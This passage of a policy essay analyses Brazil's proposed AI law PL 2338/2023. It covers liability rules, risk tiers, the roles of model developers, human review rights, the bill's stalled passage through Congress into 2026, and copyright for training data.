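If the supplier had released the update with hardly any testing, the clinic could win under all three, but under PL 21/2020 the clinic would have to prove carelessness from records the supplier holds. If the product had been accounting software rather than a diagnostic tool, the original PL 2338/2023 would have presumed fault, and the supplier would have escaped liability if it could document careful testing.

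### Business contracts and protection for victims

Adriana Rollo objected to special liability rules at the October 2023 hearing. According to Senado Federal's transcript, she argued that ordinary law was sufficient and that contracts between businesses didn't need a consumer-style rule. There is a good economic reason for this. A clinic and a software supplier can agree on a price, a warranty, a cap on damages and who buys insurance. A small clinic might sensibly accept a low cap in return for a cheaper product. If strict liability applies whatever the parties agree, the supplier will charge every customer for the extra risk, including customers who would rather insure themselves. (The original bill doesn't settle whether businesses could contract out of article 27.)

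The argument is weaker when one side writes the contract and the other clicks "accept". A hospital chain can have its lawyers negotiate a warranty, while a clinic with three doctors will probably get the supplier's standard terms. Britain's Post Office scandal is a warning about such business relationships, although the software wasn't AI. As Gastaldo recounts, the Post Office bought an accounting system called Horizon from Fujitsu in 1999 for its 13,000 branches, most of which franchisees ran. When the screen froze and a franchisee pressed "enter" repeatedly, the system recorded each press as another payment. Courts convicted more than 900 franchisees of theft, fraud and similar crimes, and the defect took 16 years to come to light.

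The franchisees were running businesses, but they had no way to inspect the software behind the accusations against them. Gastaldo thinks that similar victims in Brazil could rely on the constitutional rule that makes public service providers strictly liable. That rule wouldn't help the franchisees of an ordinary private company, who would have to rely on their contract and the Civil Code.

The broader case for protecting victims draws on the history of industrial accidents. Gastaldo explains that nineteenth-century machines made accidents more frequent and more serious, while the people who could explain an accident were mostly those who made or ran the machine. Brazilian law responded by making it easier to claim. A 1912 decree made railways strictly liable for passengers' injuries, and Congress later did the same for nuclear power and aviation. Gastaldo therefore regards a return to fault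 as an unjustifiable step backwards. (Souza's slides also list growing information asymmetry among the effects of AI, but they draw no conclusion about liability from it.)

However, Gastaldo doesn't see an urgent need for new rules either. His position is close to Rollo's on that point, but it also counts against PL 21/2020, because the ordinary law he defends already includes strict liability for harm to consumers and for risky activities. That law also weakens the 2022 warning about investment. Companies that sell to Brazilian consumers have faced strict liability since 1990, so the original PL 2338/2023 would have added risk mainly where the claimant wasn't a consumer.

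Ordinary law lacks predictability. Until judges decide whether a diagnostic system is inherently risky, neither the clinic nor its supplier knows which rule applies, and the Senate's text leaves that decision to the judges. The original bill settled it in advance with a list, but the list was too broad. Article 17 covers health applications in general, so an app that reminds people to drink water could arguably face the same strict rule as a system that detects cancer.

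Better records would help victims under any of these rules. Pacheco's bill would require businesses that supply or operate high-risk systems to use tools that automatically log how the system runs. It would also let people affected by a system ask for an explanation, which would normally be due within 15 days. In the clinic example, the log could show which update was running when the system read the scan. That could be enough to prove a defect, and if the clinic had to prove fault, it would know where to look for carelessness.

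## How Brazil should write its AI law

PL 2338/2023 covers compensation, but most of the bill sets out what companies and public bodies must do before an AI system harms anyone, such as classifying its risk and telling people they are dealing with a machine. Souza discussed this part of the bill in the Senate in October 2023, speaking for Abranet, and ITS Rio published its own comments in May 2024.

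### From the 2021 strategy to a stalled bill

Brazil had an AI strategy before it had a serious AI bill. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation adopted the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) by an order of 6 April 2021, according to a Federal Senate evaluation. The strategy sets out the state's vision, principles and priorities for AI but creates no duties for private companies.

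PL 21/2020, which the Chamber passed in September 2021, would have put general principles into law. The Senate then asked a commission of jurists to review it together with two other bills. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, according to the law firm Peck Advogados' submission, *Contribuições para regulação de inteligência artificial* (2022). Mendes was one of Souza's co-authors on the 2018 article about robot personhood. The commission wrote a new text, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced as PL 2338/2023.

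The move from principles to detailed duties was controversial. At the October 2023 Senate hearing where Souza spoke, Fernanda Rodrigues of the research institute IRIS said that principles alone couldn't deal with harms such as algorithmic discrimination. Adriana Rollo preferred a flexible law based on principles, arguing that nobody yet understood the technology's real risks (Senado Federal transcript). Rodrigues's position is stronger, at least for known harms, because a statute that only says "do not discriminate" doesn't tell a company what to test or what records to keep.

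The Senate approved a rewritten text on 10 December 2024 and sent it in March 2025 to the Chamber, where it has stalled. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, hoped that a special committee would vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB AGORA's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he postponed the vote. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Motta had a practical reason to wait, because the bill started in the Senate and any changes the Chamber makes go back to the senators, who can reject them.

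By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The Chamber had still not voted on the bill in early December 2026, but it did pass a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) compares to the EU's Digital Markets Act.

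### How the bill sorts risk

Under the original PL 2338/2023, every supplier would have to assess its system's risk before putting it on the market. The bill has two named risk levels, and all other systems fall into a third, residual group.

| Level | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state | Ban |
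| High risk | Fourteen purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring, student assessment, medical diagnosis and border control | Impact assessment and extra governance measures |
| Everything else | Song recommendations, for example | A recorded risk assessment and basic governance measures |

Under a separate rule, police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, for example to find a missing person.

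The regulator could reclassify a system that its supplier had rated too low. It could also add new uses to the lists after consulting the public and any regulator for the sector. But article 18 refers only to identifying new cases, so it isn't clear that the regulator could remove a harmless use.

That matters because several speakers at the hearing thought the high-risk list was too long. Rollo described a Brazilian start-up whose system reads medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. She said the system carried no risk but would count as high-risk because it is used in health care. But it could delay treatment if it overlooked an urgent report. Her other example, a robot that looks for pests in fields, is even weaker, because Pacheco's text covers autonomous vehicles only where their use could endanger people.

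Rodrigues thought the bill was too permissive. She wanted to ban predictive policing and the use of facial recognition for public security, partly because both could worsen racism in Brazilian criminal justice. She also recommended a paper in which a coalition of digital rights groups called for bans on credit scoring and emotion recognition.

### What Souza told the Senate for Abranet

Souza praised the jurists for moving the debate forward and asked the senators to improve the jurists' text. He argued that AI is not a sector, because it will affect logistics, maintenance, retail, content and much else. Before long, he said, a company that doesn't use AI will seem as odd as one that isn't on the internet, so the law should treat AI as the rule rather than the exception.

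The original bill already did this in one respect, because its definition of an operator includes any company or public body that uses AI, whatever its line of business. But Souza thought some of the bill's other terms still treated AI as unusual.

His main example was "person affected by artificial intelligence systems", the bill's term for people with rights under it. Souza said the phrase suggests that being affected is exceptional, when everyone will be affected many times a day. He preferred the style of the LGPD, which uses the neutral term "holder" of personal data, but he didn't propose a replacement.

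This is a fair point about tone, but "affected" also covers people who never use an AI system. A job applicant whose CV a program rejects may not know the program exists, and a term such as "user" would leave her out. The Senate's 2024 text kept the wording despite Abranet's objection and extended it to affected groups.

Souza also objected that the bill's two kinds of business, the supplier and the operator, were too few for the many companies that develop, train, customise, sell and maintain AI products. The LGPD also has two roles, the controller (who decides how to use personal data) and the operator (who processes it for the controller), and he thought regulators and companies had adapted well to them. He considered AI harder because of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build into their own products. He asked what role the law should give the developers of models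 such as Stable Diffusion, GPT and Llama.

Finally, Souza conveyed Abranet's request that the branches of government coordinate. The Senate was debating a bill, the executive had the EBIA, the data protection agency was consulting on regulatory sandboxes, and the president of the Supreme Court wanted AI tools for judges. Souza called the EBIA a first step and said Brazil needed its own position for international negotiations, especially with the G20 coming to Rio. The need for coordination was also evident at the hearing, where Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees public prosecutors, announced that the council would soon issue its own AI recommendation.

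The Senate's text meets part of this request. It creates a national system for AI regulation and governance, supervised by the data protection agency (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The system should help executive regulators work together, but it can't make the courts and Congress follow a common plan.

### An invented example: the bank loan

Suppose a large technology company releases a language model that anyone can download for free. A start-up trains it further on loan repayment records and sells the result to a bank under its own brand. The bank uses it to screen loan applications and turns down a seamstress. The system later turns out to mark down people from her neighbourhood even if they have always repaid their debts.

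Under the original bill, the bank is the operator. The start-up is probably the supplier, because it developed a credit product and put it on the market. It could argue that it only adapted someone else's work, but the finished product didn't exist until the start-up made it.

The company that made the model is harder to classify. Giving the model away doesn't exempt the company, since the definition of a supplier includes those who offer free products. However, the bill defines an AI system as one designed to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the company could argue that it had released only a component. Even if it counts as a supplier, under article 13 suppliers of general-purpose systems must assess the uses they have indicated. If the company indicated only translation and drafting, it wouldn't have to consider loans.

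If the seamstress asks the bank to explain its decision, Article 8 entitles her to know which data the system processed, where they came from and what criteria it applied. The bank knows what she wrote on her form and what score she needed, and the start-up knows which repayment records it used. If those records caused the bias, the two firms can find the problem together. But if the bias was in the original model, they may need information that only its maker has, and the bill doesn't clearly oblige the maker to help.

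The objection Souza voiced is strongest for foundation models. The roles of supplier and operator fit the start-up and the bank reasonably well, but they become less clear if the bank retrains the system on its own customers' data, because it may then be both.

A defined role for the model's maker could mean more duties or fewer, and Souza didn't tell the senators which he had in mind. Abranet's members might disagree about it, since firms that adapt models would benefit from the maker's help, while firms that make models would have to provide it. Rollo, by contrast, wanted the law to separate out developers who no longer take part in selling or using a system, and said that nobody blames the knife manufacturer for a stabbing. That comparison works when a criminal misuses a model, but it doesn't fit the seamstress's case well, because the bank used the product as intended and the product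 was already faulty.

The Senate's text largely meets this objection. It replaces the two roles with three (developer, distributor and applier), defines general-purpose AI systems and gives their developers separate duties. The start-up would be the developer of the credit system, the bank its applier, and the technology company the developer of a general-purpose system. Dropping the term "operator" also removes a confusion that Rollo had pointed out, since the word already had a different meaning in the LGPD.

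### Human review and the case for new rights

Estela Aranha, then special adviser on digital rights at the Ministry of Justice, spoke to the senators before Souza and gave a reason for keeping the chapter on affected people. She said the EU's AI Act could concentrate on risk because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gave Europeans many of the necessary rights. Brazilians lacked some of those protections, including human review of automated decisions, so the AI bill had to create them.

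Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. The company must explain its criteria if asked. It can withhold trade secrets, but the data protection agency may then audit the system for discrimination. Souza cited this right to review in 2018, but since the law changed in 2019, the review no longer has to involve a person. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means.

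Article 10 of the original PL 2338/2023 would restore human review for decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone's interests. If human review was demonstrably impossible, the company would have to offer an effective alternative.

Reviewing rejections need not be expensive. If a bank's system rejects 20,000 applicants a month, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the bank needs about 333 hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time employees. Ensuring that the reviews are good is harder. A reviewer who sees only the score will usually confirm it, so the seamstress gains little unless the reviewer can see why her score was low and has the authority to change the result.

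Souza's claim that AI will be routine strengthens Aranha's case for rights, because the more decisions companies automate, the more often people will need an explanation or a review. But the claim also counts against the bill because of the burden of small duties. Aranha said that obligations should grow with a system's impact, but article 7 would require an advance description of governance, security measures and data categories even for a song recommender.

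The Senate's text deals with this better than a change of vocabulary would. It gives everyone basic rights, such as being told that they are dealing with AI, and adds rights to an explanation and to human review for high-risk systems. A separate consumer bill that also includes human review was approved by a Chamber committee in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

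### ITS Rio's proposal and the European model

ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) went much further than Souza's speech and proposed rebuilding the bill around competition, risk control and innovation. ITS Rio wrote the note as an institution and sent it to Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, two weeks after he released a new draft in April 2024.

The institute wanted Congress to stop fixing AI risk levels in advance and instead have regulators study each sector regularly and set the levels based on evidence. It argued that the draft sorted AI in three ways at once (by the features of a use, by its area and by a company's place in the supply chain) and that these could conflict. Even uses outside the draft's two named risk levels faced more than 20 obligations.

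This would avoid treating every health app as dangerous, but it would leave people waiting for protection. Until a regulator had studied credit scoring, the seamstress's bank wouldn't know its duties and she wouldn't know her rights. The Central Bank could probably do such a study quickly, but recruitment software has no comparable specialist regulator. A list in the law, with a clear power to remove harmless uses and add dangerous ones, would solve much of the same problem.

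ITS Rio's point about competition is easier to accept. It said the draft did not address market concentration, and drew on the work of the UK competition authority, which warned in its analysis of foundation models that companies controlling essential inputs could restrict access to them. The start-up in the bank example would face this problem if its supplier stopped releasing new models. ITS Rio also warned that compliance costs would push small firms to sell themselves to large ones, citing an EU estimate that high-risk uses absorb 4–5% of available investment.

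In its note, ITS Rio called the draft a version of the European law and complained that it left out the European measures to encourage low-risk uses. ITS Rio objected to the draft's selection of EU rules, not to borrowing from them. It used the AI Act as its own model for requiring at least one regulatory sandbox, where the Brazilian draft merely allowed them, and for giving small firms easier access.

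At the hearing, Souza asked for a Brazilian approach that drew on sustainability, diversity and the country's experience of bringing different groups together to discuss technology. His request didn't specify which European rules the senators should reject.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) also said that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas, but they defended the bill. They called the idea that regulation kills innovation a fallacy and said that the proposal aims to promote responsible innovation. Mendes is hardly a neutral judge, since she was the rapporteur of the commission that wrote the original text. Still, the comparison with Europe supports both sides in part. The high-risk list closely follows the European one, from education and employment to migration and justice, while the original bill's broad chapter on individual rights has no equivalent in the AI Act. (The final Act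 does include a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.)

ITS Rio also complained that the Senate, after holding hearings and accepting written comments on the law, didn't say which suggestions it had adopted or why. The institute pointed to the Central Bank, which does give that feedback, and to the open consultation on the Marco Civil.

### Copyright and training data

In his closing remarks at the Senate hearing, Souza answered a member of the public who had asked about artists whose work AI companies use without permission. He described two ideas he had heard in Japan, from which he had just returned. One was a common technical standard, called Originator Profile, for identifying where online content comes from. It could help counter disinformation and identify protected works that generative AI uses.

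The other idea came from a Japanese minister, who divided generative AI into two stages. Developers would have a copyright exception for using works to train a model, but copyright could apply to what the model later produces. (The official transcript records an audio failure in the middle of Souza's sentence about the second stage.) Souza reported this approach without endorsing it. He told the senators that article 42 of the bill, on copyright, needed deeper discussion and that Brazil couldn't stay out of the global debate.

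Article 42 was narrower than the Japanese idea, and an ordinary technology company couldn't have relied on it. It would have allowed research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries to mine texts and data, provided they didn't unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests.

Suppose a company trains a music generator on 100,000 Brazilian songs. Under the two-stage approach, the company pays nothing for the training, and a songwriter can sue if the generator produces a copy of her melody. But most of the output will not copy any particular song, so if the generator replaces her in advertisements and background music, she would lose income and have no grounds to sue.

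Egydio and Drummond make the creators' case on this basis, arguing that AI systems need huge quantities of artistic and journalistic work and could devastate the people who make it. The bill has since moved towards their position. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that it would require AI developers to pay rights holders. Payment addresses the songwriter's complaint more directly than a rule about copies, but it is difficult to administer. If the company owed R$1 million for the 100,000 songs and divided it equally, each song would earn R$10, and somebody would still have to find the owners.

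Ana Carla Bliacheriene of the University of São Paulo told the 2023 hearing that copyright was too difficult for a general AI law and needed a separate law, with its own debate. That would let Congress settle the rules on risk and individual rights without first agreeing on who pays for training data. But creators would have to wait for the second law while companies went on training models.
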